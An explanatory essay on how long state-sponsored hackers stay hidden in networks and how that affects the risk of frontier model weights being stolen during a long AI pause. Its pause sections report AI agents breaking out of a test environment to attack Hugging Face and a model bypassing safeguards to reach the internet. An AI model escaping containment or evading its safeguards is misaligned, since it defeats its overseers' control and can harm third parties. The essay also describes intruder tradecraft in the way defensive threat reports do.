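# How long state-sponsored hackers stay hidden, and what that means for a long AI pause

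## What are dwell time and an AI pause, and why does one matter to the other?

Computer-security firms use "dwell time" to mean the number of days between the earliest evidence of an intruder in a network and the intruder's detection. If hackers leave their first trace on 1 March and the victim's staff notice them on 1 July, the dwell time is 122 days, the median for espionage cases in one widely used set of incident-response figures. Extortionists eventually have to reveal themselves to get paid. State-sponsored hackers, who work for or on behalf of a government, mostly want information or access that may be useful later, so they do best when nobody ever notices them.

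An AI pause is a deliberate halt to some or all of the training, internal use or release of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. In 2026 two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, each halted parts of their work for some weeks, and some people inside and outside those companies want a much longer pause.

Dwell time matters to an AI pause because hidden intruders could steal models during it. A developer that pauses still keeps its models, possibly for years, and they are among the things a rival government would most like to copy. An intruder who stays hidden may be unable to do harm in the second week of a pause but able to copy the models by the second year. If so, a long pause would carry a risk that a short one does not.

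### What the intruder would be after

The target is the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model. An intruder usually starts far from that file, with a foothold, which is continuing access to some part of a network, such as a mail server or one engineer's laptop. The intruder must then reach the machines that hold the weights and exfiltrate them, which means copying them to a place the intruder controls. Dwell time measures only how long the intruder was present, so after two years a group may be no nearer to the weights than it was on the first day.

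A developer cannot recall stolen model weights. It can cancel a stolen password or close an abusive customer's account because it runs the service, but a thief can run stolen weights on machines the developer doesn't control. The thief also avoids the safeguards that the developer runs around the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that check the inputs and outputs of its released models in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, and a stolen copy of the weights would not include them. The same problem applies to deliberate releases. OpenAI delayed the launch of a model that anyone could download because it wanted more safety tests first, since nobody can take weights back once they are out, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. A theft would at first put the weights in fewer hands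 than a public release, but the developer could not undo it either.

Because the theft of model weights can't be undone, finding an intruder before the copying starts matters more than how long the intruder has been inside. A defender who finds an intruder after 400 days can still keep the weights if copying hasn't started, but five days is too late if the copying has already finished.

### What a pause stops, and where it leaves the weights

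People use "pause" for different kinds of halt, which vary in where they leave a model's weights. The most common is a halt in training. Developers first put a model through a long pretraining stage, in which it learns from an enormous body of data. Later stages include reinforcement learning (RL), in which it learns by trial and error to earn rewards on set tasks. Stopping either stage does very little to protect models that already exist, because customers and staff go on using them and the weights stay loaded on a great many machines. The halt does prevent developers from creating more capable models for hackers to target while it lasts.

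A developer can also finish a model and withhold it from release while its own staff use it. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as relayed in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post. Fewer machines need to hold such a model, and the public cannot send it requests. But employees and automated agents use it every day, so the company's working network must have a route to it, and it is probably the most valuable file the company owns. Anthropic called Mythos "a model capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers".

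A halt in all use could protect the weights best. The developer could move them from every connected machine to offline storage, where hackers with a foothold in the office systems couldn't reach them. But a halt doesn't by itself take the weights offline. A company that plans to resume within months will want them close at hand, and so will one that plans to study its models in the meantime, which is what most advocates of slowing down want the time for. Amodei has called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, but researchers can't study them while the weights are in offline storage.

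No leading developer stopped all use of its models in 2026. The nearest case came after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It restored a more limited and more secure way to execute code "fairly quickly". Work on customer products continued throughout, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

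### Lengths, real and proposed

In the same post, of 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on the latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold longer. That run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller experimental runs remained stopped. Forlini describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety.

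Anthropic then announced on 31 August that it had paused higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, for "several weeks". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company paused training of unreleased models. Anthropic itself described a narrower pause covering the riskier environments, and most RL had resumed by the time it wrote. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, contrasts both companies' halts with the standard of the campaign group PauseAI, which would require a far broader and longer pause.

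Two more halts came in the autumn. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, which says the delay is mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (getting a model to behave as its makers intend). Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic may extend the delay and is continuing smaller-scale research. So at least one developer has already slowed down partly for fear of theft. Tech Trenches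 points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins, so the dates rest on the company's word.

Proposals to slow AI development involve delays of years. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argues that developers must improve their models more slowly. In a sentence quoted by the Indian Express in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says the risk of something going seriously wrong would fall greatly if slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" and they used the time on alignment. Amodei wants training to continue more slowly, rather than halt for two years, and the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

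A halt can also delay dangerous capabilities by much less time than the halt itself lasts. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that models the course of AI development, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay, with research continuing around it, pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he suspects that the model behind the figure understates the effect a little. If that is even roughly right, gaining a year or two would require a halt much broader or much longer than those of 2026.

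Lifland recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown deal that includes China. He doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, and writes that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. If negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing, he would want development to resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

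Competition also explains why the halts so far have been short. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it thought its models unsafe, keeping it only for cases where it holds a substantial lead, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses*. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies later signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, and acknowledged that no company can afford to slow down alone. Amodei says American developers' lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A pause of several years would therefore almost certainly need government backing, and a government that had agreed to stop would still have reason to want a copy of what the other side had already built.

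The two-week and six-week halts are far shorter than the median espionage stay of 122 days, and Anthropic's hold on Mythos was about as long as that median. A pause of a year or two is three to six times as long, so a group that broke in on the first day would have to stay hidden for much longer than in the typical espionage case to last until the end. But a group may have broken in well before the pause was announced, so one that looks harmless in the second week of a pause may be in the ninth month of its stay.

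### The argument to be tested

Nobody appears to have published a study that derives the risk of weight theft from dwell times. Anyone who wants to test the worry has to put the argument together first, and it seems to need five premises:

1. A state-sponsored group has, or will gain, a foothold at a leading AI developer.
2. Such a foothold can stay hidden for as long as a long pause lasts.
3. Given time, a foothold leads to the weights.
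4. So theft becomes likelier as the pause lengthens.
5. The risk would be smaller without the pause.

Premise 1 is hard to check from outside a company, and partly from inside too. Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor any credible concern of one lay behind the November delay, but the argument is about intruders the company hasn't detected, and it can't rule those out. Anthropic concluded in the spring that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, which makes an eventual foothold plausible but doesn't show that one exists. The premise also allows for a group that gets in after the pause begins, and a longer pause leaves more time for that.

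We can learn a good deal about premise 2 from past intrusions, but less about premise 3, because time overcomes only some obstacles. An intruder who needs an administrator's password can wait for the administrator to make a mistake, and over two years somebody probably will. But waiting doesn't help an intruder reach storage that has no network connection, unless somebody connects it. How much patience helps therefore depends on which obstacles protect the weights, and a developer can partly choose those.

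Premise 4 is nearly trivial as stated, because the chance that a theft, or any other event, has happened by a given date cannot fall as the date moves later. The important questions are how steeply the chance rises and whether it keeps rising or levels off once the intruder has either succeeded or been thrown out.

Without premise 5, the argument supports no conclusion about whether to pause. Suppose one developer halts training for two years while a rival with the same defences continues. Both will have held frontier weights for those two years, with whatever intruders they had, and the rival will have produced several newer and more capable models to steal. Over a fixed period, then, the pause adds no exposure. It does add exposure if we measure up to a milestone, such as the day models reach Amodei's critical levels of capability, because the pause delays that day and gives a hidden group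 more time to work. During that extra time the group could steal only a model still below the critical level, which is a point in favour of pausing. But a patient group might ignore that model and spend the extra year or two getting into position to steal the next one.

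## How long do state hackers stay hidden, and how far can the figures be trusted?

The argument about long pauses holds only if hackers can keep a foothold hidden for a year or more. The most widely used evidence on how long they stay hidden comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm that organisations call in after a break-in. Mandiant has published statistics from its investigations since 2010. Its latest report, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), draws on more than 500,000 hours of work on targeted attacks during 2025.

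Across all those investigations the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for cases in which North Koreans use false or stolen identities to get hired as IT workers and earn money for their government. These workers don't have to break in, because the victim gives them accounts, and they want to stay unnoticed for as long as the pay continues. Several had worked for their victims for more than a year before anyone found out.

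Victims' own staff first spotted evidence of the intrusion in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders such as the police or a security company alerted 34% of victims. In the other 14%, the attackers announced themselves, usually with a ransom note.

The espionage median of 122 days is much more relevant than the overall median to an AI developer worried about a foreign government. But half of the espionage cases lasted longer than that, and those are mostly the ones that matter for a long pause.

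### How Mandiant counts the days

Mandiant's investigators rarely see the break-in. They work backwards from the first alarm, through login records, file dates and network logs, to the oldest trace they can tie to the intruder. They count the time from that trace until somebody noticed the intruder, and Mandiant takes the median of the year's cases.

The count leaves out any days between the real entry and the oldest surviving trace. It also leaves out the days the victim needs to evict the intruder after discovery, when the intruder may still be able to copy files.

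A median also doesn't depend on how long the longest cases last. If every intrusion that lasted more than a year in Mandiant's data had instead lasted twenty years, the overall median would still be 14 days.

### Fifteen years of medians

The median was 416 days in 2011. It fell almost every year to a low of 10 days in 2023, then rose to 11 and then 14. The table shows selected years. Its last column starts in 2018 because that is when Mandiant's breakdown of cases by length begins.

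| Year | Median dwell time | Victims who found the evidence themselves | Cases longer than a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 6% | – |
| 2015 | 146 days | 47% | – |
| 2018 | 78 days | 59% | 19.0% |
| 2020 | 24 days | 59% | 14.2% |
| 2022 | 16 days | 37% | 11.0% |
| 2023 | 10 days | 46% | 6.2% |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% | 6.0% |

The 2021 figure of 21 days covers fifteen months rather than twelve, from October 2020 to December 2021 (Mandiant, 2022). This hardly affects the overall fall from 416 days to 14, but it is a reason not to read much into the drop from 24 days in 2020 to 21 in 2021.

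Better detection probably explains a good part of the fall. In 2011 nearly all victims learned of the intruder from somebody else, but by 2025 about half found the evidence themselves. The median time to discovery also fell between 2015 and 2025, from 56 days to 9 when the victim's own staff found the intruder, and from 320 days to 25 when somebody else told the victim.

But the kinds of intruder also changed. Mandiant (2024) named ransomware as one cause of the drop from 16 days to 10, though it still called the result "a big win for defenders".

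### What ransomware does to the median

Ransomware gangs encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, so their dwell time ends no later than the day of the demand. In 2025 the attackers themselves revealed 44% of the ransomware intrusions that Mandiant investigated, after a median of five days. The median for all ransomware cases was nine days, and none lasted more than a year.

More ransomware cases in a year can lower the overall median even if spies stay hidden for as long as ever. Suppose a firm investigates 40 espionage cases in which the hackers stayed hidden for 122 days and 20 ransomware cases in which they stayed hidden for nine days. The median is 122 days. If the firm has 40 espionage cases and 60 ransomware cases the next year, with the same durations, the median drops to nine days.

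The mix of attackers can also raise the median, and it probably did in 2025. Mandiant (2025) reports that 55% of the groups active in 2024 were criminals after money and 8% were espionage groups. In 2025 the shares were 41% and 16%. Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 days to 14 largely to espionage and the North Korean workers, and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) also links both to the growth in stays of one to six months.

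Kutscher (2026), the head of Mandiant's consulting business, announced the figures in the post *M-Trends 2026* and gave a different reason: the rise "likely reflects growing sophistication", particularly in evading defences. That may be true of some groups, but the change in the mix looks like the better explanation. If intruders in general had become harder to find, we would expect more very long stays, but the share of cases that lasted more than six months fell from 13.4% to 11.6%. All the growth was in stays of between a week and six months.

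Ransomware explains only part of the gap between 14 days and 122, though. It accounted for only 13% of Mandiant's cases in 2025. Of the other cases, 40.5% were discovered within a week and 59.2% within 30 days, so the median without ransomware is still between 8 and 30 days.

Some of these other quick cases are a different sort of extortion, in which criminals steal data and threaten to publish it. Such extortion made up 10% of the caseload. Others are break-ins that had not got far. After hackers began to exploit a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a widely used business program, Mandiant found that the intruders had done little beyond setting up footholds and looking around. Espionage cases appear to be a minority among many kinds of short intrusion, so the overall median would be a poor guide to how long spies stay hidden, even in a year without ransomware.

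### How many stays are very long

Of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, 41.5% lasted a week or less, 20.1% lasted eight to 30 days, and 26.7% lasted one to six months. Another 5.6% lasted six months to a year, 5.8% lasted one to five years, and 0.2% lasted five years or more. So about one intrusion in nine lasted more than six months, and about one in seventeen lasted more than a year.

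Those shares are based on few cases. The smallest caseload that fits all six percentages is 412 intrusions. Mandiant's separate percentages for ransomware and for everything else fit caseloads of 54 and 358, which add up to 412. If 412 is right, 23 intrusions lasted between six months and a year, 24 lasted between one and five years, and one lasted longer. The longest was in Europe, the Middle East or Africa, since Mandiant's tables show no stay of five years or more anywhere else.

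In the Asia-Pacific region, the median time intruders went undetected rose from six days in 2024 to 15 in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise to intruders who valued stealth, including spies and some thieves who studied their victims for months before diverting payments. That may well be right, but the percentages imply only 51 cases, and with so few, a handful of discoveries can shift the median a lot by chance.

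Stays of more than a year made up 19% of cases in 2018 and 6% in 2025. Mandiant concludes that dwell times are getting shorter in the long run, and for the average victim they clearly are. It is harder to tell whether there are fewer long stays, because a share also falls when the total grows. The share would also have dropped from 19% to 6% if the number of long stays had not changed and the number of shorter ones had nearly quadrupled.

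Mandiant gives a median stay of 122 days for espionage but not the spread, and very different spreads can have the same median. If defenders had the same chance of finding an intruder on every day of the stay, half of the intruders would be left after 122 days and half of those after another 122, so about one in eight would last a year and one in 64 would last two. The average stay would be 176 days. But the median would also be about 122 days if defenders caught slightly more than half of the intruders by then and missed all the others for three years. In that second case nearly half of the intruders would last two years, so a developer that pauses for that long would have much more to fear.

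The individual cases Mandiant describes suggest more long stays than a constant chance of discovery would produce. UNC1549, a suspected Iranian group, kept access to several organisations for periods ranging from months to more than two years. Intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that a China-linked group has planted in American and other networks, lasted 393 days on average, more than twice the 176 days. Mandiant singled out these campaigns for their persistence, so they aren't representative of all espionage. But they do suggest that "espionage" covers groups of very different skill, and that the better ones routinely stay hidden for more than a year.

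### Detection and theft are different clocks

Other incident-response firms' figures can't always be used to check Mandiant's, because the firms don't all measure the same thing. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives the time from break-in to data theft, which was 72 minutes in the fastest cases, about a quarter of the previous year's figure. We can't compare that with a dwell time of 14 or 122 days, because an intruder may copy everything of value within 72 minutes and then remain unnoticed for a year.

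Dwell time measures, at best, how much opportunity intruders had to reach their goals. Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40% of its 2025 investigations. The thieves often took passwords and maps of the network, which would help them stay longer or go further. Mandiant's red teams, staff who attack a client's network with permission to test it, need five to seven days on average to reach their objectives, and 58% of the real intrusions lasted longer than a week.

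The two firms do agree that intruders are hard to spot partly because they use valid accounts. Weaknesses in how organisations manage accounts and logins played a material part in nearly 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. Attackers often log in with stolen credentials, which makes it hard for a monitoring system to distinguish them from the accounts' real owners. Mandiant reports that groups seeking long-term access also live off the land, which means that they use the network's own tools and valid accounts instead of malware, and that they delete their traces.

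### Lost logs and unrepresentative clients

Investigators can trace an intrusion back only as far as the surviving evidence goes, and many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. Suppose a group enters such a network on 1 January 2025 and somebody notices it 400 days later, on 5 February 2026. The oldest remaining log dates from 7 November 2025. If no earlier trace survives elsewhere, the case goes into the statistics as a stay of 90 days.

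The executive edition of the same study, Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), warns that organisations that keep logs for the standard 90 days cannot identify how the BRICKSTORM intruders first got in. Investigators can often find older evidence, though, or they could not have calculated an average of 393 days for those cases. For example, malware left on a disk may carry an old date, and some victims keep their logs for longer.

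But the groups that most want to stay hidden also destroy this evidence. Mandiant describes a suspected state-sponsored group that removed its own entries from login records and altered the dates on files it had touched. It also deleted its malware from the disk once the program was running, leaving it only in the memory of machines that the owner rarely restarted. Other groups work from edge devices, which are the firewalls, VPN gateways and routers at a network's border. According to Kutscher, these devices have little storage and can't run the usual security tools, so investigators often find few traces to confirm that an attacker was there.

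Missing evidence of this kind makes a recorded stay shorter than the real one. The effect should be largest for careful intruders and smallest for ransomware gangs, whose intrusions last well under 90 days. The true median for the espionage cases in Mandiant's files is therefore probably above 122 days. We can't work out how far above, because the published figures don't show how often the evidence of an intrusion went back as far as the logs did.

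A second problem is that Mandiant counts only organisations that hired it, and it is harder to tell which way this skews the figures. A company whose staff catch an intruder within an hour and clean up by themselves has little reason to pay for outside investigators, so the data probably include too few of the shortest stays. But an organisation with hardly any security staff may never learn that it has an intruder, and the intruder's long stay then goes uncounted.

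High-tech firms were the largest group of Mandiant's clients in 2025, at 17%, followed by financial firms at 14.6%. A leading AI developer is more like these firms than the average victim of a break-in. It probably has stronger defences than most of them, which would shorten the likely dwell time, but also more determined enemies, which would lengthen it.

### Who is inside on the day a pause begins

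Even a complete and accurate list of intrusions would mislead anyone who took the median case as a guide to the intruders present on a particular day, because longer intrusions span more days. Similarly, most people admitted to a hospital may go home within a day or two, but a visitor to the wards will mostly meet patients who have been there for weeks.

In an invented population of 100 intrusions a year, 90 last 10 days and 10 last 400 days. The median is 10 days. The short intrusions total 900 days and the long ones 4,000, so the long ones account for about 82% of the time intruders spend inside networks. If break-ins have happened at a steady rate for some time, an average of about 11 long-stay intruders and 2.5 short-stay ones will be inside networks on any given day.

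We can do the same with Mandiant's distribution for 2025 if we assume a typical length for each band, shown in the third column of the next table. For stays of one to five years we assume two years, well below the middle of the band, and for the longest band we assume the minimum.

| Length of stay | Share of cases in 2025 | Length assumed | Share of intruders present on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
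| A week or less | 41.5% | 4 days | 2% |
| 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 19 days | 4% |
| 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 106 days | 30% |
| 6 months to a year | 5.6% | 274 days | 16% |
| 1 to 5 years | 5.8% | 2 years | 45% |
| 5 years or more | 0.2% | 5 years | 4% |

Intrusions that ended within a month account for 62% of the cases but only about 6% of the intruders present on a given day. Those that lasted more than a year account for 6% of the cases but almost half of the intruders present. The last column adds up to 101% because of rounding.

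The result depends partly on the assumed lengths. Even if every stay of up to six months lasted the maximum for its band and every longer stay lasted the minimum, stays of more than six months would still account for 38% of the intruders present, over three times their share of the cases.

A developer that announces a pause picks a day in the same way. It may have no intruders that day, but if it has one, that intruder is much more likely to be a long-stay one than a median of 14 days would suggest. The intruder would also be, on average, halfway through the stay, so one who stays 400 days would typically have been inside for 200 days when the pause began and have another 200 to go.

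These figures cover all kinds of intruders across all of Mandiant's clients. Long stays might make up a larger share of intrusions at an AI developer, because state-sponsored groups have more reason to target one than to target most companies. But its defenders may also be better at finding them.

### Intrusions that nobody finds

Mandiant can only investigate an intrusion after somebody has noticed it, so its statistics leave out hackers who took what they wanted and left without a trace, as well as those who are still hidden.

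Long stays are also underrepresented among discovered intrusions when espionage is growing. Suppose break-ins by spies double every year, and defenders find half of the intruders after a month and the other half after a year. The year-long intrusions discovered in 2025 would have begun in 2024, when there were half as many break-ins. They would therefore make up about a third of the year's discoveries, although they are half of all intrusions. Nobody knows whether espionage has grown that fast. Espionage groups' share of Mandiant's groups doubled from 2024 to 2025, which could reflect growth or defenders getting better at finding them.

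Measured dwell time can rise because people look harder for intruders. The South African news site ITWeb reported on Mandiant's figures for the year to September 2017, when the global median was 101 days, almost unchanged from 99 the year before. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, however, dwell time rose. Mandiant said this was because national police forces had expanded their programmes for notifying victims and had uncovered attacks that began long before, many of them still active. Those intrusions were not counted until they were found, so without the police work the region's figure would have been lower and more attackers would have gone undetected.

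RAND, an American research institute, went much further in its 2024 report on securing model weights, stating that most advanced persistent threats last for years before anyone discovers them. "Advanced persistent threat" is the security industry's term for a skilled group, usually state-sponsored, that works to keep long-term access to its targets.

Mandiant's figures don't support this for the intrusions that are discovered. Investigators traced half of the espionage cases of 2025 back no more than 122 days before discovery, and they would have to be missing a great deal of earlier activity, because of lost logs, for most of them to have lasted years. RAND's own source doesn't support the statement either. The footnote cites a 2017 study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of how long zero-days survive. A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know of or hasn't yet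 fixed, and how long it survives is different from how long an intruder stays in a network. A group could use a flaw that has been secret for years to enter a company whose staff notice the break-in the next morning, or it could log in with a stolen password, without any zero-day, and stay for two years. The two are related, because a long-lived flaw gives hackers a way back in after they are evicted, but nobody can work out the length of a stay from the age of the flaw.

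RAND also argues that detected operations understate what the most capable groups can do. This argument is much harder to dismiss, because staying hidden is a large part of what makes a group capable. A collection of discovered cases will therefore always contain too many of the clumsier operations. The old intrusions that European police uncovered fit this pattern, as do the groups that wipe logs and leave nothing on the disk.

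Still, this argument gives us a reason to worry more without showing how much more, and a lack of evidence can't count against it. It is also more about how capable hackers are than how long they stay. A very good group might get in, copy what it came for and leave within a week, undetected. That operation would also be missing from Mandiant's data, and adding it would pull the median down. So we can't assume that undetected intrusions are generally longer than detected ones, even if the groups behind them are better.

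The worry about a long pause holds if some state-sponsored groups stay hidden for years, even if RAND was wrong to claim that most do. Detected cases show that some do. UNC1549 stayed hidden for more than two years at some of its victims, and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group, kept its access to some American networks for at least five. The figures can't be used to estimate the chance that such a group is inside a particular AI company, because no incident-response firm has published dwell times for AI developers alone.

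## What do SolarWinds, Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon show about long-term access?

Three well-documented campaigns show what hackers do with long-term access, which statistics on dwell time don't capture. One was a Russian operation that spread through software made by the company SolarWinds, and the other two were the work of the Chinese groups Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon. In each campaign, the hackers stayed hidden in some networks for more than a year. The Russians and Salt Typhoon were there to spy, while Volt Typhoon was mainly preparing for sabotage.

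### SolarWinds

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that large organisations use to monitor their networks. Customers give Orion access to many of their machines and routinely install its updates, so anyone who could add code to an update could get into thousands of networks at once. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for attacking Orion's customers this way.

In a timeline published in January 2021, SolarWinds traced the earliest suspicious activity on its systems to September 2019. The version of its Orion software released that October already contained changes that the hackers seem to have made to test whether they could insert code. They kept testing through November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*. From 20 February 2020 they added a hidden way in, now known as SUNBURST, to new releases of Orion, and customers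 began installing it that spring. By SolarWinds' account, the hackers removed SUNBURST from the company's own systems in June, before anyone had noticed them.

In December 2020 the security firm FireEye, a SolarWinds customer that owned Mandiant at the time, discovered the malicious code in Orion while investigating a break-in at its own network. The public learned of the attack on 13 December.

SolarWinds first dated the break-in to 4 September 2019, which meant the hackers had gone undetected for 466 days. On 19 May 2021 the company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, revealed that they had been inside as early as January 2019, according to the trade news site ChannelE2E. That makes the stay about 23 months. Investigators had at first missed about eight months of one of the most closely studied break-ins ever, which shows that the oldest known trace can date from months after the hackers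 got in.

About 13 months passed between the first known entry into SolarWinds and the first tainted release of Orion. As far as anyone knows, the intruders had still done no harm to Orion by mid-2019.

At least one SolarWinds employee seems to have foreseen the danger. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the company in 2023, alleging that the hackers came in through its VPN, which staff use to log in from outside. The VPN accepted laptops and phones that the company didn't manage. A network engineer had spotted this flaw months earlier and repeatedly told superiors about it, Insurance Journal (2023) reports. The engineer warned that an attacker "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC also claimed that the company's head of information security heard about the flaw and took the matter no further, according to *SEC Charges SolarWinds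 and CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale. These claims never reached trial, because a judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025.

Some 18,000 customers installed the tainted update, but SolarWinds concluded that the hackers had actively targeted fewer than 100 of them, according to HIPAA Journal. Spies have good reason to limit how many victims they exploit, because each additional victim's security team may notice them. The hackers were also inside SolarWinds for much longer than their code, SUNBURST, was in customers' systems. No release contained SUNBURST before 20 February, so no customer can have had it for more than 297 days before the disclosure.

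HIPAA Journal lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel and Cisco among the SolarWinds victims. All four sell products that AI developers may depend on, so hackers targeting an AI developer could first spend a year preparing inside a supplier, where the developer's security staff can't see them.

Even after the disclosure, customers could not be sure that deleting the bad update had removed the intruders. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, warned that a group capable of this campaign could have used many other means.

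### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon breaks into organisations that run American power, water, transport and communications. Microsoft and the US government first warned about the group in May 2023. On 7 February 2024, American agencies, including the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published a much fuller account with several foreign partners, as Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* reported. They had seen signs that the group had kept footholds in some victims' networks for "at least five years", which puts the earliest break-ins in 2019 or before.

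CISA's joint advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure* describes how Volt Typhoon usually works. The hackers first study the target from outside, including the people who run its network. They get in through a flaw in an edge device, such as a firewall, and look for an administrator's password. They use it to log in to the domain controller, the server that checks everyone's logins on a Windows network, and copy its database of accounts and scrambled passwords. They probably crack the passwords on their own computers, where the victim can't see them doing it. They can then log in as real employees, so they rarely need malware.

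After that they do very little except maintain their access. Stolen logins stop working when people change their passwords or leave their jobs, so the hackers have to come back for new ones. At one victim they probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years. At another they copied it twice in nine months.

They also kept studying their victims. At one organisation they targeted a network administrator's browsing history, then returned about four months later for the passwords saved in the same browser and the key to decrypt them. In some cases they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours so they wouldn't set off an alarm. They also deleted selected log entries.

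A five-year stay therefore involves return visits, each of which gives defenders another chance to notice. The hackers may also not have had continuous access for all five years. The agencies write that the group targets the same organisations repeatedly over several years, which could include breaking in again after losing access.

Five-year stays are also not typical. The agencies found them at "some" of the victims they had investigated, but did not say how many or give an average length of stay. Some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security, and a leading AI developer should be much harder to hide in.

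### Ten months at a small utility

One of those small organisations, the Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments, which serves two towns in Massachusetts, has spoken publicly about its breach. Volt Typhoon was in the utility's systems from February 2023, according to The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months*. CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says* reports that the hackers used a weakness in a firewall, stole login details and posed as a legitimate employee instead of installing malware. The American Public Power Association explains that an outside contractor had failed to install a firewall patch, and that anyone with an administrator's login could reach the whole network.

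On Friday 17 November 2023, the FBI phoned Nick Lawler, the utility's general manager. Lawler suspected a scam, partly because the caller wanted him to click on a link. Federal agents arrived the following Monday and said the utility was one of about 200 victims. The utility had installed sensors on its control network a month or two earlier. These helped show where the hackers had been, but the first warning came from the FBI.

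The officials then wanted to watch the hackers at work, which left the utility exposed for about another month before it rebuilt its network from scratch. That extra month may explain the 300-day figure in SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*, because at most 289 days passed between 1 February and the FBI's call.

The hackers were after operating procedures and data on the grid's layout. *Hunting Active Threats in Littleton's Grid*, a case study by Dragos, the security firm that helped the utility, reports that they had moved close to its control systems. CBS News reports that investigators caught them before they could operate anything. CISA describes a similar case at an unnamed water utility, possibly the same utility. Over nine months, the hackers there moved through a file server, a domain controller and two other servers, the last of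 them next to the control systems.

These cases give some support to the third premise of the argument about pauses, that hackers with a foothold will reach their target given enough time. But in Littleton, the hackers hadn't gained control of anything after about nine months, even though the network had almost no internal barriers.

### Is Volt Typhoon gone?

In early 2024 American authorities disrupted the KV Botnet, a network of hijacked routers that Volt Typhoon used to hide its connections. But that March the NSA's cybersecurity director, Rob Joyce, said officials were still finding victims, according to Government Executive's *U.S. still finding victims of advanced China-linked hacking campaign, NSA official says* (2024).

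By mid-2025 the NSA was claiming success against Volt Typhoon. Kristina Walter, a senior official there, said the group had wanted to stay in American networks quietly for a very long time and "they really failed". She credited government and industry with finding the hackers and then showing others how to look for them, according to The Record's *NSA: Volt Typhoon was ‘not successful’ at persisting in critical infrastructure*. That doesn't mean every foothold is gone. In early 2026 Rob Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, told reporters that the group was still very active and that there are compromised sites "we will never find", as The Record reported. In April CISA and its foreign partners still named Volt Typhoon among the groups that use hijacked devices to spy and steal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026).

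On 28 October 2026, researchers at the telecom company Lumen revealed that Volt Typhoon had replaced the KV Botnet with a new network, which the researchers call Silent Train. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reports that the group had used it since late 2023, so it had been running for well over a year when Walter spoke. The hackers route their connections through a chain of hijacked devices, which they can rebuild in under two minutes and use for about four hours at a time. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims and warns that its count is incomplete. Energy Department facilities are among those affected, according to sources cited in *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

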